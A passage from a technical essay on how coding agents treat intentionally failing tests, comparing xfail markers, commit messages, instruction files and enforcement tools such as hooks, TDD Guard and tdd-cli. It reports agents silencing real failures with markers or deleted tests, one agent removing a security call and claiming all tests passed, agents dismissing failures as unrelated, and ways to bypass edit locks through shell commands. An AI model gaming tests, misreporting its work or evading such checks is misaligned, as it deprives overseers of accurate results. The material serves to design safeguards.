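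The tool can show that a test and a description disagree, but recognising an intended failure is a related but different problem, because neither the test nor the description records when the owners want the code to change. Given the rule that a bill must add up, the tool should find no conflict with `test_marked`, although the team doesn't want the function changed this week. It should report a conflict with `test_current`, although the team keeps the 99 on purpose. The rule doesn't cover `test_tip`, so the right verdict there would be inconclusive. Biyani and Dvijotham have a similar example from SymPy, where the description was about stacking matrices and the altered assertion was about multiplying them.

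### No count of removed markers

No published study appears to have counted how often coding agents remove expected-failure markers, rightly or wrongly. The claim that they do so rests on practitioners' experience and on reasoning from related experiments.

The nearest large comparison, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), covers test edits of every kind. It compares 18,375 pull requests that show signs of a coding agent with 95,759 that don't, from 391 Java repositories. It also cites an earlier study by the same team, in which agent-supported pull requests more often added tests, while those by developers alone more often modified or deleted existing ones. That finding doesn't support the idea that agents are especially quick to tamper with old tests. But neither study separated out markers for intended failures, and *Testing with Coding Agents* notes that pooled comparisons can mislead,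 because projects that use agents may test differently for other reasons.

Directly counting how often agents take intended failures for defects would require giving them unrelated tasks in repositories with some marked tests whose bug is still present and some whose bug is gone. Without tests whose bug is gone, an agent that never touched a marker would look perfect.

### The opposite errors

An agent that never changes expected-failure markers will eventually rely on an outdated one, and an outdated marker that isn't strict can hide a new fault. A commenter on the PHP bug tracker (2008) raised this risk but had checked the PHP 5.3 tests and found no passing test with a marker. In a CleverThis repository, however, 22 test scenarios still had expected-failure tags after developers had fixed the bugs.

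An agent can also add a marker to silence a real failure. If its change to `split_bill` broke the case of four people, marking that test `xfail` would turn the suite green just as a repair would. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a framework for enforcing TDD on agents, states that agents disable or delete tests to get a green suite, but it relies on other work for this and gives no rate. The four agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* never added a skip marker. They edited test files in 445 of their 504 steps, as the tasks required, but an agent's version of the project never passed in a step where the original tests failed. Unlike ImpossibleBench's tasks, these had honest solutions, which probably accounts for much of the difference in results.

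A silenced failure and an intended one can look alike. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes an exercise in which a colleague has hidden a failing test. A few lines in pytest's shared configuration file remove the test from the run, so the suite reports that 12 of 12 tests passed. GPT-6 Astra read the files, noticed that the full suite had 13 tests, and asked the colleague why one was missing. He replied that the test covered a format nobody really sends and was disabled only until later work on the parser. He also asked the agent not to mention it in the release note.

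That may be an excuse or a decision to postpone a repair. Asking revealed a reason that was missing from the test output, and somebody could then judge it. Restoring the test without asking might have overridden a real decision, and trusting the 12 passes would have hidden the failure from everyone else.

### When to edit, ask or leave alone

An agent rarely knows for certain whether a failure is intended, so it has to weigh the possible mistakes. The following rule is an illustration with invented costs. Let *p* be the probability that the failure is intended. Editing an intended failure costs 10, leaving a real defect costs 4, and asking costs 1 whatever the answer. A correct edit and a correct decision to leave the test alone cost nothing. The expected costs are:

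- edit: 10*p*
- leave alone: 4(1 − *p*)
- ask: 1

Editing has a lower expected loss than asking if 10*p* < 1, or *p* < 0.1. Leaving the test alone has a lower expected loss than asking if 4(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 0.75. Between these two thresholds, the agent should ask.

| *p* | Edit | Leave alone | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | edit |
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 | ask |
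| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | leave alone |

When a test fails right after the agent's own edit and passes without it, *p* is low, unless the test has a strict marker or records a faulty result. For a test with a marker, a clear reason and an open ticket, *p* is high. For `test_tip`, *p* is somewhere in between. The function has no `tip` parameter and never had one, which suggests a feature in progress, but a careless merge could have dropped the parameter. Checking the commit history takes little effort and might settle the question, so the agent should do that before it interrupts anyone.

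An old skip marker without a reason is also worth asking about. Of the still-disabled tests whose reasons Kim and colleagues looked up, 10% had an open issue and 22% had no entry in the issue tracker. *p* is 0.1 if only the open issues count as good reasons, and 0.32 if the tests without an entry count too.

The losses differ between projects, and the thresholds change with them. If nobody is available to answer, the agent can only edit or leave things as they are, and it should edit only if *p* is below 4/14, or about 0.29. An unattended agent can often still ask in a weaker sense, by leaving the test red and describing it in its final message. Asking never gives the smallest expected loss if the loss from asking is more than about 2.9, as it might be if the agent's questions held up a whole team. Biyani and Dvijotham's figures for SpecGuard give an idea of that loss. If SpecGuard stopped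 a task only for a detected conflict, it would catch 57% of the altered tasks and hold up 6% of the sound ones. If it also stopped for every inconclusive verdict, it would catch about 92% of the altered tasks but hold up roughly 24% of the sound ones.

A wrong edit can also be far worse than a 10 on this scale. In one of their examples, the description required the agent to keep a call that resets a website visitor's session identifier, which helps stop attackers from taking over the session. An altered test failed as long as the call was there. The agent removed the call and reported that all tests passed. If such an edit rates 100, the agent should make it without asking only if *p* is below 0.01. If a person reviews every change before merging and would catch most mistakes, a wrong edit might rate only 2, and the agent could edit at any *p* below 0.5.

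## How a test can say that its failure is intended

An agent can easily check whether a failure is intended if someone has recorded the decision where the agent will look. Nobody has done this for `test_tip`. The team could record the decision in the test file, using a comment, a descriptive test name, or a marker that gives a reason and an issue number. It could also keep the test in a separate directory or on a separate branch, or explain the failure in the commit message, the pull request description, the instruction file or the request.

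The table compares these places, assuming that the marker is strict and that CI requires a green suite before a merge.

| Where the signal is | Does an editing agent see it? | Can a machine check it? | Does it lapse after the repair? | What can it hide? | Can the change be merged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| marker with reason and issue | yes, beside the test | yes | yes, the suite fails until someone removes it | another fault in the same test | yes |
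| comment | yes, beside the test | no | no | new failures, as the suite is already red | no |
| test name | yes, and in the failure report | no | no | the same | no |
| separate directory | yes, in the path | only whether the test is there | no, someone has to move the test | every change in its results, if CI leaves it out | yes, if CI leaves it out |
| separate branch | only if it checks the branch | only which branch it is | yes, at the merge | new failures on that branch | not until the test passes |
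| commit message | only if it reads the history | only the format | yes, it describes one commit | new failures, as the suite is already red | no |
| pull request description | only if it opens the page | only the format | only if someone updates it | the same | no |
| instruction file | usually, at the start | no | no | any failure, if the wording is broad | no |
| request | yes | no | yes, with the task | any failure, if the wording is broad | no |

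### What the agent sees

An agent that edits `test_bill.py` will probably read a marker or a comment, because it is next to the test. An agent that only runs the suite won't see the marker's reason in pytest's default output, but it will see the name of every failing test. Renaming `test_tip` to `test_tip_option_not_written_yet` would put the explanation in the failure report, but the name becomes false as soon as someone writes the option.

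A marked test may not need much explanation during unrelated work, because it doesn't turn the suite red. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark on updating tests after a code change, describes agents as working in an "execute-fail-fix" loop. In one case, three agent configurations all repaired the three tests that the change had broken, but none updated a fourth test that was out of date and still passed. An agent that works this way has little reason to open `test_marked`, but it would notice a red `test_tip`. The benchmark covers broken, outdated and missing tests, not marked ones, so applying its result to markers is an inference.

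Commit messages can help coding agents. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, gave agents faulty patches to repair, with or without a history that split each patch into small commits. In the project pydantic-xml, the fault was a misplaced call that cleared an XML element before the program had read it. Without the history, one agent deleted the call and broke three other tests. With the history, the agent learned from the commit message why the call was there and moved it to the right place.

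However, the researchers put this history in the agent's context, whereas an agent that receives only a request has to decide to run `git log`. A commit message can also be wrong. In another of Jiang and colleagues' cases, a generated message called some deleted line breaks "redundant", although deleting them had caused the bug. One agent kept proposing the right fix but doubted it because of the message, and ran out of steps without changing the code.

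A pull request description is even further away, usually on a website outside the repository. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment in which agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. This result is for policy files, but it suggests that relying on any document the agent has to choose to open is risky.

### After the repair

Of the nine signals, only the strict marker makes the test suite fail when the marker is out of date. This suits agents that find their work through failures. With the other kinds of signal, such as a comment, a name or a separate directory, someone has to remember to edit the text or move the test.

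A script could look up each marker's issue number and report the markers whose issues are closed. Those markers would be candidates for removal, but some might still be needed. In CleverThis's repository, developers kept some expected-failure tags after closing the issues because the repairs had dealt with other aspects of the bugs.

An outdated entry in an instruction file can lead a coding agent to break working code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI on projects whose instruction file contradicted the existing code. Claude Code's choices matched the code 7.5% of the time, and Codex CLI's 0.8%. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to agree with the file, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests failed. Adding one sentence that gave the code priority raised these rates of matching the code to 94.4%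 for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex CLI.

A general rule about intended failures is safer in the instruction file than a list of them, because a list can go out of date. Suppose the file says that `test_tip` must fail because `split_bill` has no tip option. If someone adds the option but leaves that line in the file, an agent might remove the option to make the test fail.

Recording why a rule exists may help people and agents prune it later. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) had agents shorten real instruction files with and without comments giving the reasons for the rules. Agents using the shortened files satisfied 44.2% of the constraints when the pruning agent had seen the comments and 37.6% when it hadn't. This result comes from a single run of 680 task–instruction pairs, and the reasons in the comments were reconstructed.

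### Hidden failures and merging

Marking a test as an expected failure hides any further fault in that test, though the `raises` option limits this somewhat. Without a marker, the test report shows every failure, but the suite fails whether or not there is a new fault, so the overall result can't be used to detect one.

The reader then has to compare individual failures, and agents may dismiss them too easily. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features in stages, records 367 stages that ended with failing tests. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent said that the failure was unrelated or already existed. Some of these statements may have been correct, but agents also overlooked earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. A broad instruction to ignore known failures would give such agents another reason not to investigate them.

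How a team handles a long-lived failing test usually depends on whether the failure blocks merging. If CI must pass before a merge, the team can use a marker or keep the test out of the required run. CleverThis' *fix* (2026), a merged pull request, set out to tag the failing tests and open an issue for each, so that CI would pass while the failures stayed on record.

The reason and issue number matter because a bare marker is ambiguous. Bernstein's *flake handling* describes a bot that looks for tests with at least two failures and two passes, adds `@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=False)` to them, and opens a pull request. In a repository with such a bot, a marker without a reason could mean a known bug or a flaky test.

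### The dispute over markers

*Test-driven development for AI agents*, a guide dated 19 March 2026, forbids markers in TDD tests. Its fundamental rule is that "your internal reasoning must not leak into the artifacts you produce". Even if the agent knows that a test will fail, it should write the test in its final form, with no `xfail` or skip marker and no comment about the bug. The explanation belongs in the commit message, which describes one change at one point in time.

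For the missing cent, the guide's procedure would go like this:

1. Commit `test_plain` unchanged, with a message explaining that it should fail and that a later commit will repair the function.
2. Push the commit and wait for CI to record the failure. On the Jenkins CI server that the guide assumes, pushing the repair too soon would abort the run and lose the record.
3. Repair `split_bill` without touching the tests, then push again.
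4. Write the pull request description for the finished work, citing the failed run and the passing run as evidence.

The guide gives several reasons. Someone who reads the tests six months later should find a specification of correct behaviour, without a history of how it was developed. The failing run shows that the bug is real, and a reviewer can check the test before any code exists. The message also tells review bots that comment on single commits not to raise a false alarm.

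Another benefit, especially with agents, is that the repair commit should contain no changes to test files, so a reviewer can treat any such change as suspect. With a marker, every correct repair has to edit the test file, if only to delete the marker, and the reviewer has to check that the agent didn't also alter the assertion.

Ganssle puts the marker beside the test because he wants the main branch to contain tests for bugs that nobody has fixed yet and features that nobody has built. He suggests telling users "I would be happy to accept an xfailing test for this", which also shows them that the maintainers hope to fix the problem.

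The guide's argument about evidence only partly counts against markers. With a strict marker, the run before the repair isn't red, but pytest still records an expected failure, and it reports the unexpected pass after the repair. The guide's argument about later readers is stronger, because a marker that is added and removed within an hour is of no use to them.

Both sides argue from practical experience. The guide gives no figures for how often agents misuse markers, and Ganssle, who wrote in 2021, didn't have coding agents in mind.

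### Minutes on a branch, months on the main branch

Considering how long the failure will last resolves much of the disagreement. The guide's bug scenario is about someone who has found a bug and wants to fix it now. The guide has no scenario for a bug that the team will leave until next quarter. If `test_plain` went onto the main branch in that situation, CI would block everyone's merges, and the explanation would soon be buried under hundreds of newer commits. Someone reading the test six months later would find it failing with no explanation, which is the opposite of the guide's aim.

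The marker is of little use on a branch where the repair follows within minutes. The agent would add a line and then delete it, and the deletion would put a test edit in the repair commit.

Ganssle also suggests marking tests written "in TDD style" until the feature exists, but the guide forbids this. Ganssle's approach is better when the tests go onto the main branch weeks before the code, while the guide's rule is better for a feature that takes an afternoon on one person's branch.

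The overnight wait for a reviewer to approve `test_tip` falls in between. The guide calls for this wait so that a person can approve the tests for a new feature before the agent implements it. If only one agent works on the branch, a clear commit message is probably enough, because the user can repeat the point in the next request. If other agents work there too, a strict marker is safer, because they may never read the commit message and could add an unwanted tip option. Removing the marker the next morning only takes deleting one line.

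Some teams squash a branch when they merge it, combining its commits into one. The separate test commit then disappears from the main history, and its message may be lost too. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) notes that one large commit and a series of small ones can contain the same changes but behave differently in review, in reverts and when a tool searches the history. A team that relies on the guide's commit messages as a lasting record has to keep the commits separate.

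If it does, the main history contains a commit with a failing test. Jiang and colleagues cite the Linux kernel's guidelines, which require the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series. One reason is `git bisect`, a command that searches the history for the commit that introduced a fault and may stop at any commit along the way. A failing test doesn't necessarily break such a rule. For their Python projects, Jiang and colleagues count a version as runnable if pytest can find and load its tests, even if some then fail. `test_tip` would pass this check because it fails only when it calls the function. A test file that imports a function that doesn't exist yet wouldn't load, so none of its tests would run. The guide allows the agent to write an empty stub in such cases.

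So a test that will pass before its branch is merged needs no marker. If the team merges while the test still fails, someone adds a strict marker with a reason as part of the merge. A team that copies the guide's ban on `xfail` into its instruction file should limit the ban to tests that the agent will make pass on the same branch. Otherwise, an agent could take the ban as permission to remove the markers from old bug tests.

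### How far written instructions bind agents

A request or an instruction file works as a signal only if the agent follows it. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured whether agents do in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The instruction file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The rule was simple, a program could check it, and no agent wrote the comment in sessions without the file.

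With the file, the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed the rule for about 60% to 68% of functions. McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule around within it, and added further instruction files, but none of these changes made a detectable difference. A second file that contradicted the rule by telling the agent not to put comments inside functions also made no detectable difference. Compliance was 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it.

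The task affected compliance more. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent wrote a button component, usually a single function, and 71.3% when it built an analytics page. It was 45.1% when the agent restructured an existing sidebar, the only task that consisted mainly of changing old code. Because there was only one such task, the experiment can't show that editing old code caused the lower compliance.

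The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in a session, though not steadily. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and recommends trying to replicate it. If it holds for other rules, it would be a problem for tests that are meant to fail, because an agent often encounters the failing test near the end of its work.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' work on 500 software issues under the usual prompt and under one that either required a new test file or forbade new test files and scripts. The models started or stopped writing test files as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks.

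This range is easy to misread as a compliance rate. It counts only tasks on which the model's behaviour changed, and Gemini 3 Pro, which accounts for the 36.8%, already wrote test files on 62% of tasks before anyone asked. The study's task counts also give the share of tasks with a new test file under each prompt:

| Model | New instruction | With the usual prompt | With the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
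| GPT-5.2 | write a test file | 2.4% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write a test file | 62.0% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no test files | 97.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no test files | 88.4% | 14.6% |

Models told to write a test file nearly always did, but two models told not to write one still did on 15% and 30% of tasks. Agents may therefore also disregard an instruction to leave an intentionally failing test alone, since that too asks them not to make an edit. The comparison is imperfect because different models received the two instructions, each model ran only once per task, and Gemini's prompt repeated the instruction after every action.

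Neither study measured whether an agent leaves a failing test alone, so their percentages can't predict how often an agent would obey "do not fix this yet". McMillan's rule asked for a harmless addition, and following it never left the test suite failing. Chen and colleagues counted new test files, and every task still called for a repair. Neither experiment included an expected-failure marker or a request to stop at a failing test.

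Evidence from real projects is messier but includes rules about testing. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files from open-source projects with the commits that agents made under them. Across the 2,053 rules that could be checked, agents followed a rule in an average of 59.8% of the commits it applied to. Few rules were near this average, since agents followed 54.4% of them every time and 37.3% never. The average was 49.2% for the 270 testing rules, compared with 63.6% for rules on how to write the code.

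These figures are rough because half of the rules had no more than three relevant commits, and 67 of the 94 automatic checks that the researchers inspected tested the rule correctly. Some checks were too lenient and others too strict. The method can't cover a rule such as "run the test and confirm that it fails", because following it leaves no trace in a commit. Removing a marker does show up in a commit, but the study's categories don't separate rules against doing so from other testing rules.

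Voria and colleagues advise writing one concrete behaviour per rule and avoiding phrases such as "when appropriate". They also suggest, more tentatively, moving workflow rules into tools. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a similar system that turned rules into automatic checks. Compliance was 67.0% with the rules in the prompt alone and 88.3% with the checks.

An agent can also follow a rule faithfully and still do the wrong thing. *Why 'Always Run Tests' in AGENTS.md Makes Things Worse*, a practitioner's post, recommends rules such as "If a test fails, fix the implementation, not the test", and defines a task as complete when the tests exit without failures. These rules protect assertions from tampering. But an agent that applied them to `test_tip` would write the tip option, and one that obeyed them with an unmarked bug test would repair the bug. The post also tells the agent to stop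 and report after three failed attempts, which doesn't help here, because the tip option would work on the first attempt. An exception for intended failures would remove the conflict:

```
- Some tests fail on purpose. Before you change a failing test, or
  change code to make it pass, read its marker and the commit that
  added it.
- If either one states that the failure is intended, leave the test
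  failing and name it in your final message.
- Treat every other failure as real.
```

The first rule directs the agent to the history, which it might not open otherwise. The last keeps the exception from excusing new failures.

### Wordings for `split_bill`

The wordings below apply these points to the missing cent and the tip option. Nobody has tested them on agents.

For a bug that will stay on the main branch for months, the marker should explain why the test fails, who may remove the marker and when:

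```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(
    strict=True,
    raises=AssertionError,
    reason="Bug #12: split_bill loses the remainder (99, not 100). "
           "The repair is postponed. If your change makes this test "
           "pass, delete this marker in the same change. "
           "Otherwise leave it in place.",
)
def test_marked():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100
```

Before the repair, people and agents find this reason in the test file or in the output of `pytest -ra`, and its last sentence applies. After the repair, pytest prints it when it reports the unexpected pass, and the instruction to delete the marker applies. The wording lets anyone remove the marker because anyone could make the repair by accident. A team that wants to approve the removal first can name the person to ask.

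The reason includes the wrong total, 99, so that anyone who runs the test with `--runxfail` can tell whether it still fails because of the known bug.

For a test that will fail only briefly on a branch, the guide wants the commit message to cover what the test checks, why it should fail and what will follow:

```
test: add a test for the tip option

test_tip checks that a tip is added to the bill before it is split.
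It should fail on this commit with a TypeError, because split_bill
has no "tip" parameter yet.

The expected total (120) is waiting for review. Please do not add the
option or change the test before then. A later commit will add the
option without changing the test.
```

The prefix `test:` follows Conventional Commits, a format that labels each commit by type. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 36.7% of the instruction files with rules on commit messages require this format. The second paragraph adds a detail missing from the guide's model, that a person still has to approve the test. Once the option is finished, the pull request description can cite this commit's failed run and the later passing run. In many projects, that evidence can go in the test plan, which the same paper found to be the item most often requested in rules on these descriptions.

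If a task should end with a failing test, the request has to define success, because the agent may otherwise assume that the goal is to make every test pass. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) includes a real prompt of this kind, for an agent that installs a project so that its tests can run. The researchers had copied in tests from a later version of the project, and they explained this in the prompt. They described a run with "4 failed, 128 passed" as a complete success and told the agent not to try to make the tests pass. They also listed the failures that do matter, such as a missing dependency that keeps the tests from running.

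The same approach works for the tip option:

```
Write one test, test_tip, for a tip option in split_bill. A bill of
100 cents for four people with tip=20 must add up to 120.
```

The option does not exist yet, so the test should fail with a
TypeError about "tip". That failure is the result I want. Run the
test, show me the failure and stop.

Do not edit bill.py. Do not mark or skip the test. If it fails for
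another reason, such as an import error or a misspelt name, correct
the test.

You are done when test_tip fails for the reason above and every other
test gives the same result as before.
```

The request describes the steps and avoids the term "TDD", partly because an agent may take the term to include the implementation. *agentic testing*, a practitioner's report, also found that naming a test technique changes less than one would hope. Agents tended to write their usual tests inside the new framework or to use the technique only superficially. Describing the steps makes this less likely.

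The agent that only has to correct a comment in `bill.py` needs a shorter note. Its request could add, "`test_tip` fails because the tip option is waiting for review. Leave the test and the option alone, and report any other failure." This exempts only that test and gives the reason. The instruction "Ignore failing tests" would also have prevented the unwanted tip option, but the agent could then have broken the bill for four people without mentioning it.

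## Checks that do not depend on the agent's reading

Even a well-worded marker or request works only if the agent reads it and acts on it. Some safeguards work however the agent interprets a failing test. For example, a program can reject a change to a marker, or keep `bill.py` locked until a person approves `test_tip`.

### Lint rules for markers

A linter is a program that searches source code for unwanted patterns without running it. Sarj's Python lint rule *defect-xfail-requires-strict* reports an error when an `xfail` marker gives a bug as its reason but isn't strict. In the rule's example, a marker with the reason "BUG: wrong status code" causes an error until someone adds `strict=True`.

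The rule would reject a plain marker on `test_marked`, assuming that "known bug" counts as naming a defect. This keeps an outdated marker from going unnoticed after a repair. The rule doesn't stop an agent from deleting the marker, because it only checks tests that have one. It also doesn't cover several kinds of test, such as those that need a network, and an agent could satisfy it by rewording the marker's reason.

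Scientific Python, a guide for research software, has a broader check, PP305, which looks for the `xfail_strict` setting in a project's pytest configuration, so it doesn't depend on how the reason for an expected failure is worded.

### Checks on the diff

TestSeal, a tool for Python projects, compares the tests before and after a change and reports signs that they have become weaker. In its demonstration, `assert total == Decimal("19.99")` becomes `assert total`, which accepts any total except zero. Its eight rules cover changes such as removed assertions, new skip and `xfail` markers, and wider tolerances. It doesn't run the tests or use a language model, so the same input always gives the same report. By default it only reports its findings, but a team can set a severity at which the check fails.

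These rules are better at catching an agent that silences a real failure than one that alters a test meant to fail. None of the eight covers removing a marker, so an agent could probably delete `xfail` from `test_marked` without triggering a warning. Changing 100 to 99 in `test_plain` might also go unreported, because the new comparison is as specific as the old one.

A stricter check reports every change. Tessl's *Assertion Integrity*, a set of rules for coding agents, relies on stored hashes, which are short codes computed from the text of the assertions. A hook, a command that runs automatically at a set point, blocks the commit if a hash no longer matches. This would catch the change from 100 to 99, and hashing the markers too would catch their removal, but the hook would also block every legitimate edit to either.

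*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, gives an idea of how often that would happen. In the study, 472 of the 1,259 fixes with file data changed test files, and 56% of those only added test cases. The rest modified or removed existing ones, so a check on existing markers and assertions would have fired on at most about one fix in six. The rate could be higher for bug repairs, which are meant to change what the program does.

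### Write access by phase

A project can also restrict which files an agent may edit. While the agent writes a failing test, it can edit only test files, so it cannot start the implementation early. While it writes the code, it can edit only production files, so it cannot change the tests' markers or assertions.

In Claude Code, a hook can enforce this. Anthropic's guide gives a script that runs before each edit and compares the file's path with a list of protected patterns. If the path contains one of them, the script blocks the edit and prints a reason. Otherwise it stays silent, which according to Anthropic's reference leaves the normal permission rules in force. To protect the production code until someone has reviewed `test_tip`, a team could change the list to this:

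```bash
PROTECTED_PATTERNS=("/bill.py")
```

The pattern needs the slash because the script looks for a match anywhere in the path. Without it, `bill.py` would also match `test_bill.py`, and the agent couldn't write the test.

A lock on a whole file also blocks legitimate edits, such as correcting a comment in `bill.py`. The lock in the example applies only to Claude Code's Edit and Write tools, so an agent could still change the file with a shell command such as `sed`, unless another rule prevents it.

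*TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* describes a system in which the model can't write files itself. The model proposes a patch, and a separate program checks its format, the paths it touches and whether it suits the current phase. If the patch passes these checks, the program applies it and runs the tests. If the tests fail, the model gets at most three repair attempts, and fewer if the same failure occurs twice in a row. The paper doesn't measure the effect of this design.

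### Separate agents for tests and code

Another approach is to have different agents write the test and the code. alexop.dev's *A Claude Code TDD Skill* describes a set-up with three agents, one each for writing the test, writing the code and refactoring. Each starts with a fresh context, so the test writer can't shape the test around an implementation it has already planned. The agent that writes the code is told to fix the implementation and leave the test alone.

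Those are still instructions. All three agents can write files and run shell commands, so nothing prevents the second from changing an assertion. Splitting the work also doesn't make their judgement independent. Liang and colleagues point out that agents with different roles may share a model, a context or a mistaken specification. If the request doesn't make clear that `tip=20` means 20 cents for the whole table, both agents could take it to mean 20 cents per person.

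The workflow could even lead an agent to implement a feature too early. It starts when a user asks for a new feature, and it doesn't allow any phase to be skipped. A user who wants only a failing test for the tip option might therefore get the option as well.

### TDD Guard

TDD Guard is a hook for Claude Code that judges what an edit does as well as which file it touches. According to its documentation, it blocks production code when there is no failing test, and code that goes beyond what the current test requires. A check works roughly like this:

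1. A reporter, an add-on for the project's test runner, saves the results of each test run.
2. When Claude Code is about to write or edit a file, or update its to-do list, it first runs the hook.
3. The hook sends the proposed change and its context, including the test results, to a second language model with a set of TDD rules.
4. If the second model finds a violation, the hook blocks the edit and explains what should happen instead.

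The documentation for TDD Guard names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the default judge. By default, the checks run through the user's Claude Code subscription, but a team can use a paid API key instead. Either way, each edit the hook checks needs an extra model call, and the documentation gives no typical price or delay. Users can choose a faster or more capable model, exempt files such as documentation, and switch the guard on or off during a session. The on/off setting is in a project file, so a team also has to keep the agent from editing it.

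The guard enforces the order of TDD, which doesn't always protect an intended failure. Suppose `test_tip` is waiting for review and the agent correcting the comment tries to add the tip option. TDD Guard's documented rules should allow the edit, because a test is failing and the new code does only what that test requires. A team could add a rule about tests under review, but the judge would need a way to identify those tests.

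The opposite problem could arise with `test_marked`. If a user asks the agent to fix the missing cent, the judge might conclude that no test is failing, because pytest reports the test as an expected failure. The agent would then have to remove the marker before starting the repair.

In April 2026, checks on edits made through shell commands were still on the project's roadmap, so an agent could also get around the guard that way. The judge is a language model, so it can misread a test just as the agent can. captain-hook's *Test Integrity* is a similar hook that looks for weakened tests. It runs after an edit, covers only Claude Code's Edit tool, and tells the judging model to allow the change when unsure.

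### A tool that alone advances the phase

tdd-cli is a command-line tool that relies on test results instead of a second model's judgement. The team first writes a plan that lists each step and its test. The agent then works on the files and runs `tdd advance`, the only command that changes the phase. The tool runs the tests itself, works out from the results whether the step is complete, and makes the commit. An agent can't move on by claiming that a test failed.

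For the tip option, the agent writes `test_tip` and runs the command. If the test fails, the tool commits the test and any empty stubs that the plan allows. If the agent has already written the option, the tool leaves that code out of the commit and records that it was written early, but doesn't block the edit. If a test passes on its first run, the agent can't complete the step until it shows that the test can fail. The same rule applies to characterization tests such as `test_current`, which have their own type of step because they should pass from the start.

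tdd-cli also handles older failures in a way that suits intended ones. At the start of a run, it records which tests already fail, and it later ignores those failures when it looks for new ones. If `test_tip` was red before the agent began unrelated work, the tool would have no reason to demand a repair. Each new run also reports which failures are new since the last one, so a list of tolerated failures can't grow unnoticed.

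| | TDD Guard | tdd-cli |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | before an edit | when the agent runs `tdd advance` |
| What decides | a language model | test results and changed files |
| Code before a failing test | blocks it | records it |
| Main cost | a model call for each checked edit | a detailed plan and extra test runs |
| Main gap | edits through the shell | an agent that doesn't use the tool |

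The tool records early code instead of blocking it because, according to its documentation, strict rules cause false alarms and a blocked agent "improvises around them". The documentation also notes that the tool can't force an agent to use it, so it comes with hooks for Claude Code that redirect ordinary test commands and keep the agent from stopping early. On a single-user machine, an agent could find and alter the tool's records. A more elaborate set-up keeps them under a separate account.

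### Claims and measurements

No one appears to have independently measured how well any of these tools protects intended failures. The documentation for TDD Guard and tdd-cli describes what the tools do but gives no success rates. Liang and colleagues similarly treat the documents for two related resources as descriptions of a design, not as evidence that it works.

alexop.dev does give figures. Claude Code activated the TDD skill about 20% of the time, and about 84% after the author added a hook that reminded it to consider its skills. The first figure is an informal estimate, and the second matches one from another developer's test of more than 200 prompts. Both measure how often the agent started the workflow, not whether it followed it. The most relevant result is still the experiment cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, in which turning rules into automatic checks raised compliance,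 but that was for rules in general.

Enforcing a red phase would change what agents do. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 patches in which agents had edited tests while repairing software issues. In 83.3% of them, the agent wrote all of its surviving test edits in the same step as the last necessary code edit, or later. Only 8.7% had a record of tests failing before the fix and then passing. These figures don't show whether enforcement would also improve the software, and the small Thoughtworks experiment found no clear benefit from TDD instructions.

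### Two checks on the `split_bill` tests

Suppose a team uses two of these checks. A CI script compares the markers and assertions in each test function in `test_bill.py` with those on the main branch, and fails if any of them has changed. A hook also locks `test_bill.py` while the agent works on production code. The table shows how each check would respond if it were the only one:

| Agent's edit | Is it right? | CI script | File lock |
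|---|---|---|---|
| change 100 to 99 in `test_plain` | no | fails | blocks |
| delete the marker while the bug remains | no | fails | blocks |
| delete the marker after the repair | yes | fails | blocks |
| change 99 to 100 in `test_current` after the repair | yes | fails | blocks |
| write the tip option without a request | no | passes | allows |
| weaken a helper function in another file | no | passes | allows |

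The third row shows a false alarm. The agent has repaired `split_bill` correctly and should now delete the strict marker, but the lock prevents it. Without help, the agent can make the suite pass only by undoing the repair or getting around the lock. The CI script is less of an obstacle, because the agent can make the edit and a reviewer can approve it later.

A better script would use the fail-to-pass criterion. It could allow the removal of a marker if the assertion is unchanged and the test, run with `--runxfail`, fails on the old code and passes on the new. This would allow the edit in the third row but still reject the one in the second. A person should still review the change to `test_current`, because the test would also go from failing to passing if the repair were wrong and the expected total matched it. TestSeal lets a team list findings that someone has reviewed and accepted, so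 they don't block the change again.

The last row is a miss. Suppose `test_marked` calls a helper function in a file named `checks.py`:

```python
# checks.py
def check_total(cents, people):
    assert sum(split_bill(cents, people)) == cents

# test_bill.py
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, reason="known bug: loses the remainder")
def test_marked():
    check_total(100, 3)
```

An agent changes `==` to `>=` in the helper. The CI script finds no difference in `test_marked`, and the lock doesn't cover `checks.py`. The test still fails because 99 is less than 100, so the marker stays and the suite still passes. Later, someone tries to fix the function by rounding every share up, which makes the total 102 cents. The weakened test passes, the strict marker reports an unexpected pass, and somebody deletes the marker although customers now pay two cents too much.

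If the agent had written `<=` instead, the test would have passed on the faulty code and the strict marker would have made the suite fail. The marker therefore catches some weakened assertions, but not the one the agent wrote.

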